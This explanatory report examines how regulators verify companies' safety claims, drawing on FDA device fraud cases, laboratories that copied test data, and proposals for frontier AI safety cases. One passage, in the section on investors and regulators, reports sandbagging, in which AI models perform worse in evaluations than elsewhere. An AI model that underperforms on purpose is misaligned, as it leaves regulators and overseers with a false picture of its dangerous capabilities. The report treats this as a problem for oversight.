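# Verifying AI developers' safety claims made to win regulatory permission

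## What is a safety claim made to win permission, and how can it mislead?

Companies in many industries need an official's agreement before they can sell a product, test it on the public or raise money from strangers. To get it, they may claim that an implant will not break, or that an AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The official seldom repeats the work behind such a claim and instead reads the company's written account of it. The company ran the tests, employs the engineers who watched them and keeps the raw records.

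A favourable decision is worth a great deal to a company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale, and its *PMA Approvals* describes approval of a high-risk device as "in effect, a private license". The company cannot sell the device without it.

Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry, and it is large in artificial intelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than a hundred experts, points out that developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. The FDA knows that a device exists because somebody has applied to sell it, but a regulator may not know that an AI system exists if its developer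 uses it only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training to show that it has authority over a system, but it cannot compel the developer to hand over those facts until it has shown that authority.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Medium-risk medical devices usually reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the reviewer makes this comparison using the maker's file, which now averages more than 1,000 pages, over twice its length in 2009. The file does not usually have to include clinical data showing safety and effectiveness, which is one reason clearance tends to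 cost much less and take much less time than the alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

The alternative is premarket approval, which the FDA reserves for the riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than rely on a comparison alone, and it runs clinical studies to do so.

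Securities disclosure works differently. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks to investors. According to the SEC's *Investing in an IPO*, staff check the document for gaps and for conflicts with the disclosure rules, and they will not let the sale go ahead if they have reason to believe that the document is inaccurate on an important point. But they do not judge whether the investment is good or guarantee that the disclosure is accurate. The company and the others who prepared the document are responsible for its accuracy, and investors rely on it when they decide whether to buy.

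A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The developer would write the case, someone else would review it, and a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator would rely on the argument and the review. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument.

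A permit for frontier AI would be a government licence that a developer needs before it may release a model. No general US law requires one. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation, the idea behind such a permit, as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on them. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider such a regime seriously, but only after much preparation.

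Lessons from medical devices apply only partly to AI. A device is a fixed product with a stated use. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, its maker must notify the FDA again if it changes the design in a way that could significantly affect safety, or gives the device a major new use. A frontier model has no single use, and the same model may serve hospitals, banks and schools. Bengio and colleagues also note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. Carpenter and Ezell give the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason why simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI badly. A test report on a model therefore goes out of date sooner than one on a device, and it covers a smaller share of what customers will do with the product.

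Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover an AI system from first design to retirement. They compare this approach with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test without a crash is only one step in the argument that it is safe.

### One detector, six ways to mislead

A hypothetical company makes a bedside monitor that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tells the FDA, its customers and its investors that the monitor is "98% accurate".

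The crudest way to mislead regulators is to falsify the data, either by reporting a trial that was never run or by altering the results of one that was. After a congressional subcommittee began looking into US generic drug makers in 1988, investigators found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's staff guide *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*.

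Selective testing can mislead a reviewer without any forgery. Suppose that the monitor is really right 90% of the time and that the company runs twenty trials with fifty patients in each. The chance that at least one trial will come out at 98% or better by luck alone is roughly even. If the company submits only that trial, a reviewer who checks every number in the file against the patient records will find nothing wrong. To detect the omission, the reviewer needs a list of all the trials that the company started. AI developers face a similar temptation with model cards, their published summaries of their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reason to show their systems in a good light and may choose what to disclose.

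Or the company may leave out a fault it knows about. Its engineers have noticed that the sensor drifts after six hours, but the trial lasted only four. The 98% figure is accurate for the trial, but a nurse on a twelve-hour shift will still rely on it. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of procedures for staff, counts such an omission as an untrue statement, just as it does a false figure.

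A claim can also be true when the company makes it and become false later. A year after launch, the company switches to a cheaper sensor, and by autumn its own complaint files suggest that accuracy has fallen to 85%. The company still advertises 98% in its brochure and has not told the FDA. Its original application was honest, but it is at fault for not correcting the claim.

A safety claim can also mislead by concluding more than its evidence supports. If two patients in a hundred have sepsis, a monitor that never sounds an alarm is 98% accurate, even though it misses every case. A small sample can also make a result look stronger than it is. Forty-nine right answers out of fifty is 98%, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

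For example, the company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts. It scored about 98% on academic text, but Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday prose. On a mix of human and AI writing of that non-academic kind, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces.

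The students had published the poor results along with the good ones, so the case involves both overreach and selection. Workado was seeking customers rather than permission, but an applicant to a regulator could do the same thing. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that bars the company from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

Last, a safety claim can misstate the company's own conduct. The maker of the sepsis monitor tells the FDA that it calibrates every unit before shipping and that a doctor reviews each missed case. In fact it calibrates one unit in ten, and the doctor left last year. Testing a few monitors might never expose this, so somebody has to look at the calibration logs or talk to the staff. AI developers make many similar statements, such as who can access a model's files or who watches for misuse.

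An accurate account of safeguards can still give false comfort if the safeguards do little to reduce risk. Critics of AI companies call this "safetywashing". Feakins and colleagues use an older term from safety engineering, "paper safety", for a safety case used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

### Lies, errors and forecasts that fail

A company can give the same wrong figure for different reasons. If the chief executive knows that the monitor is right 90% of the time but signs a document that puts it at 98%, that is a lie. If an analyst copied the number from the wrong column and nobody checked, it is a careless error. It is an honest forecast that failed if the company wrote that it expected next year's version to reach 98% and had decent grounds for thinking so, but the version reached only 93%.

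A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed is harmed just as much whether the false safety claim was a lie or an error. The FDA takes a similar view when it decides whether to trust an application. Drug makers asked the agency to promise to prove intent before holding up an application. It declined in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), because sloppiness also makes data unreliable. A pattern of errors on important matters can be enough for the agency to question the rest of a company's data. If the bad data came from a contractor, the FDA considers, among other things, whether the applicant knew or should have known.

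To punish fraud, courts require more than a false statement. The statement must be *material*, and the speaker must have acted with *scienter*. A false statement is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the regulator or investor who relies on it, as a claim about the monitor's accuracy would be. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, jurors judge materiality by the circumstances when the statement was made, so a claim that becomes false later requires a separate duty to correct it. Scienter means intent to deceive or, in many US courts, recklessness about the truth. Negligence is not enough under the main securities-fraud statute, as the Ninth Circuit's *Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly* explains, so the analyst with the wrong column would probably not be liable.

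Companies have even more latitude with forecasts and opinions, within limits. In a case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court (2015) held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become an untrue statement of fact because it turns out wrong, but an opinion the speaker never believed does count as one. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that an honest opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out, because investors will assume that the company made some sort of inquiry first. Phrasing a claim as a belief, as in "We believe that our monitor is 98% accurate", is therefore a poor defence for a company that never ran a trial.

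An AI safety case is in large part a forecast of what a model will do when used by people the developer has never met. If the model later causes harm, that alone does not show that the developer deceived anyone. An investigator would have to find out what the developer knew when it made the claim and how hard it had looked for risks.

### Strong for investors, harmless for the regulator

A high accuracy figure for the sepsis monitor helps the company with the FDA, hospitals and shareholders alike, so a sceptical official knows that if the figure is wrong, it is probably too high. With frontier AI, investors and regulators can want different results. Investors pay for a capable model, while a safety regulator may want assurance that it cannot do certain things, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case built on an "inability argument",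 which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, so a low test score helps the developer's case.

If a developer overstates what its model can do, others may expose the error by trying and failing to repeat the result. Showing that a model *cannot* do something is harder, because the tester has to make a serious attempt to get the model to do it, with good prompts, proper tools and enough time, and still fail. This effort is called elicitation, and a developer that does too little of it spends less money and gets a more reassuring result. Even a diligent tester can underestimate a model. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

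A developer can honestly tell investors that its model is good at ordinary biology and tell a regulator that the same model is no help with weapons. But if the developer promises the skills of an expert virologist in its prospectus and describes a model that would be useless to a novice in a laboratory in its safety case, an official who has read both documents should ask for the test records behind each.

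It is also getting harder for developers to argue that their models are incapable of serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Once a developer accepts that its model may be capable of harm, its safety claim rests on the safeguards, and it is again tempted to overstate how well they work. An outsider with access to the model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but only the company's staff and records can show whether anyone reads the misuse alerts.

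## How have device makers misled the FDA, and how were they caught?

The FDA relies on device makers to be honest in their applications and in reporting problems once a device is on sale. Three manufacturers that abused this reliance were convicted of crimes, in 2003, 2011 and 2024. All three had found real faults in their products and hid them from the agency or played them down. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of inventing test data, as several generic drug makers had done in the 1980s.

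### Endovascular Technologies: 2,628 missing reports

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the aorta, the body's main artery, that can kill the patient if it bursts. Endovascular Technologies, a Californian subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold an implant called the Ancure to treat it. The FDA approved the Ancure in September 1999. The delivery system that carried the implant into the artery could jam inside the patient, and the surgeon might then have to open the abdomen and cut into the aorta to remove the system. Prosecutors later had no complaint about the implant once it was in place.

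Federal law requires a manufacturer to send the FDA a Medical Device Report when its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Endovascular almost certainly knew about such events. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (2003), the FDA had approved the Ancure on condition that a company sales representative attend every operation, and staff repeatedly tabulated the failures for company officials. The company had filed 172 reports by the time sales stopped in March 2001. It later admitted that it should have filed another 2,628, including reports of 12 deaths and 57 operations that turned into emergency open surgery.

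The company sold 7,632 of the devices. The reports on file at the FDA amounted to roughly one incident for every 44 devices, but the real figure was more than one for every three.

Sales representatives also coached surgeons through an untested way of freeing a jammed delivery system by breaking off its handle and pulling out the catheters inside one by one. If it worked, the surgeon avoided open surgery and the company avoided a reportable event. Neither the surgeons nor the representatives had been trained in the technique, and the FDA had not agreed to it. After a patient died in one such operation, a group of employees concluded that the FDA had to be told. The company did not tell the FDA, and its representatives kept describing the technique in operating rooms.

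In July 2000 an FDA inspector came to the company's headquarters and asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company provided a list of 55 complaints when it knew of hundreds, and an inspector cannot tell from a list alone whether it is complete.

Three months later, seven employees wrote anonymously to the FDA. (The agency's account, *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* (2003), mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from the office of Senator Edward Kennedy.) An investigation that the company authorized then found that some of the accusations were true. In March 2001, Endovascular disclosed the handle-breaking to the FDA, along with 2,623 missing reports, five fewer than it eventually admitted to.

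The letter reached the FDA thirteen months after the agency approved the Ancure. The criminal investigation took much longer, and the company pleaded guilty in June 2003 to ten felonies. One was for the false list, and the other nine were for selling a "misbranded" device, which in device law covers a failure to file required reports as well as a misleading label. The company paid $92.4 million, of which $49 million settled civil claims over what Medicare, Medicaid and the veterans' health system had spent on the devices. Endovascular and Guidant agreed to a corporate integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general. By then the Ancure was back on the market, with new warnings for customers and new instructions for doctors.

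### Guidant's defibrillators: a safety repair reported as a minor change

About ten weeks after its subsidiary pleaded guilty, Guidant itself sent the FDA a false report about the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, an implanted defibrillator that shocks the heart if its rhythm becomes dangerous.

Guidant discovered in 2002 that the Prizm could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. It altered the device that April and again in November, when it added an insulating sleeve. The maker of a device in the highest risk class needs the FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, but it can mention lesser changes afterwards in an annual report. Guidant put the November change in its August 2003 annual report and wrote that the change did not affect the device's performance. It admitted in its guilty plea that this statement was false, as the U.S. District Court, District of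 Minnesota, recounted in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010).

The repair seems to have worked, since the court noted no reports of short circuits in Prizms made afterward. But the false description gave the FDA no reason to ask about earlier Prizms, some of which were already inside patients.

A second model, the Contak Renewal, had a similar fault. In July 2004 Guidant learned about a patient in Spain whose doctor had tested his Renewal and seen a yellow warning screen, which suggested a problem with the leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart. The doctor checked the leads, found nothing wrong and sent the man home, where he died about a week later when the device failed. Guidant stopped shipping Renewals in August but kept marketing those already out of the factory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure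 to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, the company also advised its sales representatives to tell doctors that "nothing was broken".

In March 2005, when Guidant knew of twelve short circuits, it sent doctors a "product update" on how to respond to the yellow screen. The update left out the fault, the Spanish death and the other incidents. New instructions meant to reduce a health risk are legally a "correction" to the device, which Guidant had to report to the FDA within ten working days but did not. It had told the agency about the twelve incidents, but in separate documents unrelated to the update. An FDA employee would have had to find those documents and work out that they described one design flaw.

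In 2005 a 21-year-old student died when his Prizm short-circuited, and the two Minneapolis cardiologists who had treated him, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, investigated and found out why. Hauser was well placed to investigate because in the 1980s he had been president of a pacemaker company that later became part of Guidant. According to a court filing cited in MPR News' *Judge adds probation to $296M fine in Guidant device plea deal* (2011), Guidant admitted the problem only after the two doctors went to the media. The company disclosed the faults in both models in June 2005, about three years after it first altered the Prizm and 22 months after the false report. The FDA classified the company's safety advisories as Class I recalls, its most serious category, according to the Justice Department's case page *US v. Guidant LLC*.

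In February 2010, after a four-year investigation, prosecutors charged Guidant with two misdemeanours over the false annual report and the unreported correction. Boston Scientific had bought the company in the meantime. The two sides agreed on a fine and forfeiture (the surrender of money or property linked to a crime) of more than $296 million, with no probation. Hauser and Maron objected in a letter to the court, which the Indianapolis Business Journal quoted in *Judge rejects controversial Guidant plea agreement*. They said that the government should have prosecuted "the individuals responsible" and pointed out that Boston Scientific's shareholders would bear the whole fine. Lawyers for patients called Guidant a repeat offender and cited the Endovascular case.

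Judge Donovan Frank rejected the deal that April, mainly because it did not include probation. Prosecutors had told him that probation would be meaningless for a subsidiary that had no assets or business left. But Frank noted that Guidant had changed its corporate form less than two weeks before the government filed charges, and he wrote that a company should not escape probation this way.

Frank did agree with the prosecutors that he could not award patients any compensation. As many as 20,146 Americans may have received one of the devices, but the two crimes concerned what Guidant had told the FDA, and Frank found no evidence that either crime had itself injured anyone. The false report was about the November 2002 alteration, which had made the Prizm safer. Guidant had failed to send the agency a copy of the March 2005 update, but the update had reached the doctors who needed it. A company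 can therefore admit to misleading a regulator about a dangerous product and owe the product's users nothing in the criminal case.

In January 2011 Frank accepted the same fine of $253,962,251 and forfeiture of $42,079,675 but added three years of probation. Guidant had first given him more information about its compliance policies and community service, according to *Judge Adds Probation To Guidant Plea Deal*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News. During probation the company had to file quarterly reports and let probation officers inspect its records without notice. The officers could read the records themselves, whereas the inspector at Endovascular had received a list that the company drew up for him.

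### Magellan Diagnostics: a fault found during clearance

Endovascular and Guidant misled the FDA about products it had already approved. Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, knew about a fault in its product while the agency was still deciding whether to allow its sale.

Magellan makes the LeadCare devices, which measure lead in blood. Lead can permanently damage a young child's health, and after a falsely low reading, families may not look for the source, such as old paint or a bad pipe. In June 2013, while the FDA was reviewing the LeadCare Ultra for clearance, Magellan learned that the device could read too low. It did not tell the agency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*.

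The FDA cleared the Ultra that August. In September, two of Magellan's own studies found that the reading rose the longer a blood sample sat in the treatment chemical before the test, so a laboratory that tested at once might get a falsely low result. Some of the results failed the company's acceptance criteria, and the final report recommended loosening the criteria. These details come from a warning letter that the FDA sent the company four years later, *Magellan Diagnostics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 532743* (2017). Magellan put the Ultra on sale despite these results, in December 2013 according to prosecutors and in September according to the FDA's letter.

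Magellan's tests that year also showed signs of the same fault in an older model, the LeadCare II. That model brought in the most revenue and performed more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States between 2013 and 2017. The FDA later found the problem only in blood drawn from a vein. The LeadCare II mostly tested blood from a pricked finger, so most of its results were probably accurate.

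Customers found the fault themselves in August 2014, when they repeated tests on the Ultra and got higher readings the second time. In October another customer found that the Ultra's results disagreed with those of a different analyser. Neither check required access to Magellan's files. In November the company wrote to its customers that it had "recently identified" the problem and that its pre-launch clinical studies had not shown it. It said they should let each sample stand for 24 hours before testing.

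The FDA heard nothing from Magellan until April 2015, and the company may not have come forward willingly. The indictment of three of its executives alleged that an outside consultant had threatened to tell the agency if Magellan did not, according to the Massachusetts prosecutors' *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy, Wire Fraud*. Magellan's malfunction report repeated the claim about its clinical studies and rated the risk as low, or as zero if customers waited the 24 hours. The FDA, which later published the report with a *Cover Page for April 2015 MDR*, typically receives between 800,000 and 1,000,000 device reports a year. It uses malfunction reports to look for trends, and one that describes a small, solved problem is easy to overlook.

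The agency missed another clue in an application. While it was reviewing a newer model, the LeadCare Plus, Magellan added the 24-hour wait to the proposed instructions and described its revisions as "minor updates". The FDA cleared the Plus in 2015. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device centre, later explained that Magellan had not told reviewers about the risk (Mezher, *FDA Warns of False Results With Common Lead Test*, 2017). Still, the reviewers had the new instruction and might have asked why the test needed a day's wait when previous models could run it at once.

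Meanwhile, Magellan's owners were preparing to sell the company. According to the indictment, the chief executive told an employee to stop studying the fault in the LeadCare II because the company needed "plausible deniability". Meridian Bioscience bought Magellan for $66 million in March 2016, and the chief executive received a bonus of about $2 million. Magellan notified the FDA about the LeadCare II that November, more than three years after its own tests had pointed to the fault.

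The FDA grasped the scale of the problem in March 2017, when Magellan applied to clear another version. An agency spokesperson told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that reviewers going through the data found customer complaints dating back to 2014. When they asked more questions, Shuren said, they learned that the company had underestimated the risk and lacked adequate data to show that its remedy worked. In May the agency warned laboratories to stop using all LeadCare devices on blood from a vein.

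The FDA also asked Magellan when it had first discovered the fault. Its representative said late 2014, after the customer complaints. Magellan then sent the agency a timeline that omitted its 2013 studies. But FDA inspectors inspected the factory from May to the end of June, and the company gave them at least one of the September 2013 studies. The agency's warning letter in October quoted from both studies.

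Part of the cause lay outside Magellan's product. At the FDA's request, Becton Dickinson, which makes blood collection tubes, tested LeadCare devices with its own tubes. According to the FDA's *Safety Issue on Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Testing Systems*, the company found that a chemical in some of the rubber stoppers released gases that bound to the lead and kept the test from detecting it. Magellan may well not have known this in 2013. Its offence was concealing that the readings were wrong, which it could have reported without knowing the cause.

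In 2024 Magellan pleaded guilty to two counts of selling a misbranded device. It agreed to pay a total of $42 million, made up of a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients who could show that the fault had cost them money. Prosecutors also charged it with conspiracy to commit fraud but deferred that case under an agreement with the company. *Magellan Diagnostics Pleads Guilty to Criminal FDCA Charges* (2024), another release from the Massachusetts office, and the Justice Department's case page, *U.S. v. Magellan Diagnostics, Inc*., put the fine at $28.1 million, which would bring the total to $48.3 million. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the announced total and reappears in the release on the sentence, *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*.

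This time prosecutors also charged individuals, and Magellan's former chief executive, chief operating officer and director of quality assurance all pleaded guilty in March 2025. The crimes they admitted carried up to three years in prison for each misbranding count and up to five for a false statement, according to *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Plead Guilty to False Statements* (2025). Raymond (2025) reported for Reuters that prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charges against the chief executive and recommend a prison sentence of a year and a day.

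None of the three was sentenced to prison. As the Massachusetts office announced in *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* (2025), Judge Patti Saris gave the chief executive a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and the chief operating officer nine months and $20,000. The director of quality assurance received a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine. The judge sentenced them in October and November 2025, more than twelve years after Magellan found the fault.

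### The three cases side by side

| Company | Kind of misstatement | First detector | Delay | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endovascular Technologies | Left out 2,628 malfunction reports; gave an inspector a false list of complaints | Seven employees, by anonymous letter | 13 months from approval to the letter | Ten felonies; $92.4 million; corporate integrity agreement |
| Guidant | Reported a safety repair as a minor change; did not report a correction | Two cardiologists, after a patient's death | About three years from the first repair to public disclosure | Two misdemeanours; $296 million; three years' probation with unannounced inspection of records |
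| Magellan Diagnostics | Hid a known fault during clearance; later lied about when it found the fault | Customers who repeated their tests | 14 months until customers noticed; 22 months until the company told the FDA; nearly four years until the public warning | Two misbranding counts; $42 million; home detention for three executives |

No FDA reviewer first exposed any of these deceptions by reading the original application. Endovascular and Guidant committed their crimes after approval, so reviewers could not have found them that way. Magellan's application is a fairer test of what a reader can find, and it did not mention the fault. Reviewers did uncover the scale of Magellan's problem from an application for a later model, two and a half years after customers began complaining to the company.

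Three prosecutions cannot show how often companies deceive the FDA, or how often they succeed, because prosecutors can charge only the deceptions that somebody uncovers. Criminal cases probably also understate how often reviewers catch false claims, because when a reviewer spots one in time, the FDA can reject the application and the matter may never reach court.

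## What does the FDA check before clearing a device, and what does it miss?

FDA reviewers judged Magellan's LeadCare Ultra by the file the company sent them. Nearly all the evidence in such a file comes from the applicant or laboratories it pays.

### From comparison device to decision

A company seeking 510(k) clearance for a sepsis monitor first chooses a comparison device, known as the predicate. The monitor must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that the monitor is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. A reviewer can look up the predicate in the FDA's records. However, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that many predicates had little rigorous clinical testing themselves,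 so a gap in the evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next.

The company then assembles its test reports. For the monitor, these would cover accuracy, electrical safety and software. If a sensor touches the skin, they would also cover biocompatibility, meaning whether the materials poison cells, irritate the skin or cause an allergy or fever. Many biocompatibility tests use animals, and makers often hire outside laboratories to run them. For some tests, the company can replace the full results with a declaration that the device meets a recognised standard.

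The federal regulation on what a submission must contain, 21 CFR 807.87, also requires someone at the company to sign a statement that the company believes, to the best of its knowledge, that all the data are "truthful and accurate and that no material fact has been omitted". The part about omission covers a company that leaves out a known fault, as Magellan did. But because the company vouches only for what it believes, it can sign honestly and still submit results that a laboratory invented.

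FDA staff first check that the file is complete, and then a lead reviewer and specialists read it. If they have questions, the agency can pause the review and ask for more information, and the company normally has up to 180 days to answer. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. It can learn a lot by asking good questions, as it eventually did with Magellan, but the answers also come from the applicant. If the FDA finds the monitor substantially equivalent to the predicate, the company may sell it. If not, the company can return with better data or try another route to market.

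For some devices, an outside organization accredited by the FDA does the first review, and the agency makes the final decision. In its September 2026 report *Medical Devices*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for stronger policies on how the FDA audits these organizations.

Under its bioresearch monitoring programme, the FDA can also send investigators to laboratories and clinical trial sites to compare study reports with the original records. The programme covers data for both clearance and premarket approval, but the FDA can clear a device without any such visit. The agency normally inspects the factory before it grants premarket approval, but a 510(k) device usually goes on sale first. Inspectors visit its factory later, either on a schedule based on risk or because something has gone wrong.

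### Copied results from three laboratories

In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that a growing number of the outside laboratories they hired were producing results that were invented, copied from other companies' submissions or otherwise unreliable (*Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, 2024). Many of these laboratories were in China and India. The agency had been unable to clear devices whose files contained such data, and it told makers to check every result they had not produced themselves.

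Six days later, FDA investigators arrived at Mid-Link, a testing company in Tianjin, and found records of several animals in the same study gaining exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. When asked, the company's president and a study director both agreed that so many animals could not have done this. The director explained that when technicians could not get a steady reading from the scales, they added something to the previous day's weight. Mid-Link's internal inquiry had reached the same conclusion, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024). The study director had not noticed the pattern, and the invented weights went into the final report.

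The same letter describes training records for the staff who graded redness and swelling on animals' skin. Every practice score was zero, so the laboratory could not show that its staff would recognise a reaction if they saw one.

The investigators then visited SDWH, a Soochow University laboratory in Suzhou. In one test of whether a material kills cells, a machine had measured six samples in each group, but a technician picked only five for the analysis. Final reports to clients on such tests stated that there had been only five. The sixth result remained in the electronic data, but the laboratory's quality staff had checked only a transcribed copy. According to the FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), SDWH had also found duplicated data in some of its own reports but had not amended them by the time of the visit, and the investigators could not tell whether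 it had informed the device makers.

Both laboratories received warning letters in September 2024, mainly about poor supervision, bad records and the treatment of animals. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA did not plan to authorize submissions that relied on the laboratories' results and was assessing the effect on past submissions.

The FDA made its more serious accusation after comparing test reports. In December 2024 it wrote to Mid-Link that cell tests from different dates had identical or nearly identical results. Different groups of guinea pigs, also tested on different dates, had started with identical sets of body weights. Mid-Link replied that it had opened an investigation and asked for a meeting. The FDA (2025) turned down the meeting, concluded that the laboratory had copied or falsified results, and rejected all data from its studies until the laboratory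 could show that it had fixed the problem. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it was rejecting SDWH's data as well.

The FDA told Mid-Link, the laboratory, that after the copying it had "no reason to believe" that any of the data were reliable, and it did not try to sort the good studies from the bad. This spares the agency from proving each study false, but it also penalises device makers whose tests the laboratory may have carried out properly.

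CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou, became the third laboratory on the list in June 2026. Investigators who spent nine days there in January 2025 found that nine guinea pig studies, run by four different directors, shared six photocopied pages of original data, including the technicians' signatures. The templates for the final reports already contained observations, results and conclusions, which the laboratory had not marked to be changed for each study.

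The FDA had announced this visit ten days in advance, which gave the laboratory time to prepare, but the photocopies were still there. All the study folders on the archivist's portable drive were last modified on or about January 5, the day before the investigators came. Staff said they had been adding study protocols and forms they had never archived. Even after these additions, the archive room held only seven of the first 21 study records the investigators asked for, according to the FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025).

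The agency then compared the laboratory's test reports, as it had with Mid-Link. The FDA (2026) told Huatongwei that guinea pigs' weights before and after treatment matched those in reports on other devices from other dates, and sometimes the animals' identification numbers matched too. In seven studies, surgeons had implanted test materials at 560 sites in the muscles of 84 rabbits, and the records mentioned no bleeding, infection or other problem. The laboratory answered that experienced technicians wrote "normal" when they judged a symptom unrelated to the device. The FDA objected that a symptom must be recorded before anyone can determine its cause.

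Huatongwei gave several explanations for the matching weights, including that animals raised in similar conditions grow alike and that it might not have looked after the animals well enough. The FDA replied that poor care would probably make the weights vary more. Some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the agency was already rejecting.

The FDA now publicly lists the three laboratories in its *Notifications on Data Integrity*. According to Lachman Consultants (2026), the FDA updated its notice on June 25, 2026, and again reported an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories. Its public notices about the laboratories do not give the number of devices already on sale that rely on their tests. A device with copied test results may still be safe, but nobody has properly checked its materials.

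### Why one file was not enough

A device maker can catch some fabricated data by reading its own laboratory report. It is suspicious, for example, if every animal gains exactly half a gram, and the FDA expects applicants to notice such things. Copied data is harder to spot because the numbers may have come from a real test. A table of ten guinea pigs weighing between 300 and 330 grams looks ordinary, even if the same table also appears in another company's file.

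The fraud becomes obvious when somebody puts the two tables side by side. Suppose each animal is equally likely to weigh any whole number of grams from 300 to 330. One animal will match its counterpart in another study about once in 31 tries, so a single match proves nothing. The chance that all ten will match, in order, is one in 31 to the tenth power, or less than one in 800 trillion. Even if the FDA held 10,000 such studies and compared all 50 million or so pairs, the chance of finding a full match by accident would be less than one in 16 million. Real weights cluster around an average, so coincidences are more common than this, but ten matches in a row would still be extremely unlikely.

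Device makers cannot make this comparison because they do not see each other's confidential files. Lenz (2025), in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, writes that a company cannot know whether its laboratory has given the same data to another customer, and that many companies lack the expertise to check the results at all. The FDA admitted in its February 2024 letter that companies may find this difficult. The agency receives every company's files, so it is in a much better position to compare them.

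The method works only if applicants run the same standard tests and submit the individual measurements, because a file that contains only "no reaction" matches thousands from honest laboratories. A careful forger could also defeat it by inventing new numbers for each client with believable variation. The FDA has caught laboratories that reused old data, and it may well have missed some that fabricated data more carefully.

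Comparison would not have exposed Magellan either, because no other applicant's submission contained the fact that it left out.

### AI-enabled devices: advertising and recalls

The FDA clears a device as the applicant described it, but the company writes its own advertising. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) checked whether companies' marketing agreed with the public clearance summaries for 119 devices with a significant software component. They identified the devices by manually reviewing 510(k) clearances from November 2021 to March 2022.

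The web pages and clearance summaries were consistent for 96 of the 119 devices. For 15 others (12.6%), the web pages advertised AI or used related terms such as "machine learning", but the summaries did not mention AI and the devices were not on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Another eight were borderline, with words such as "smart". The maker of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, promised "cutting-edge AI", but the device's clearance summary referred only to an algorithm.

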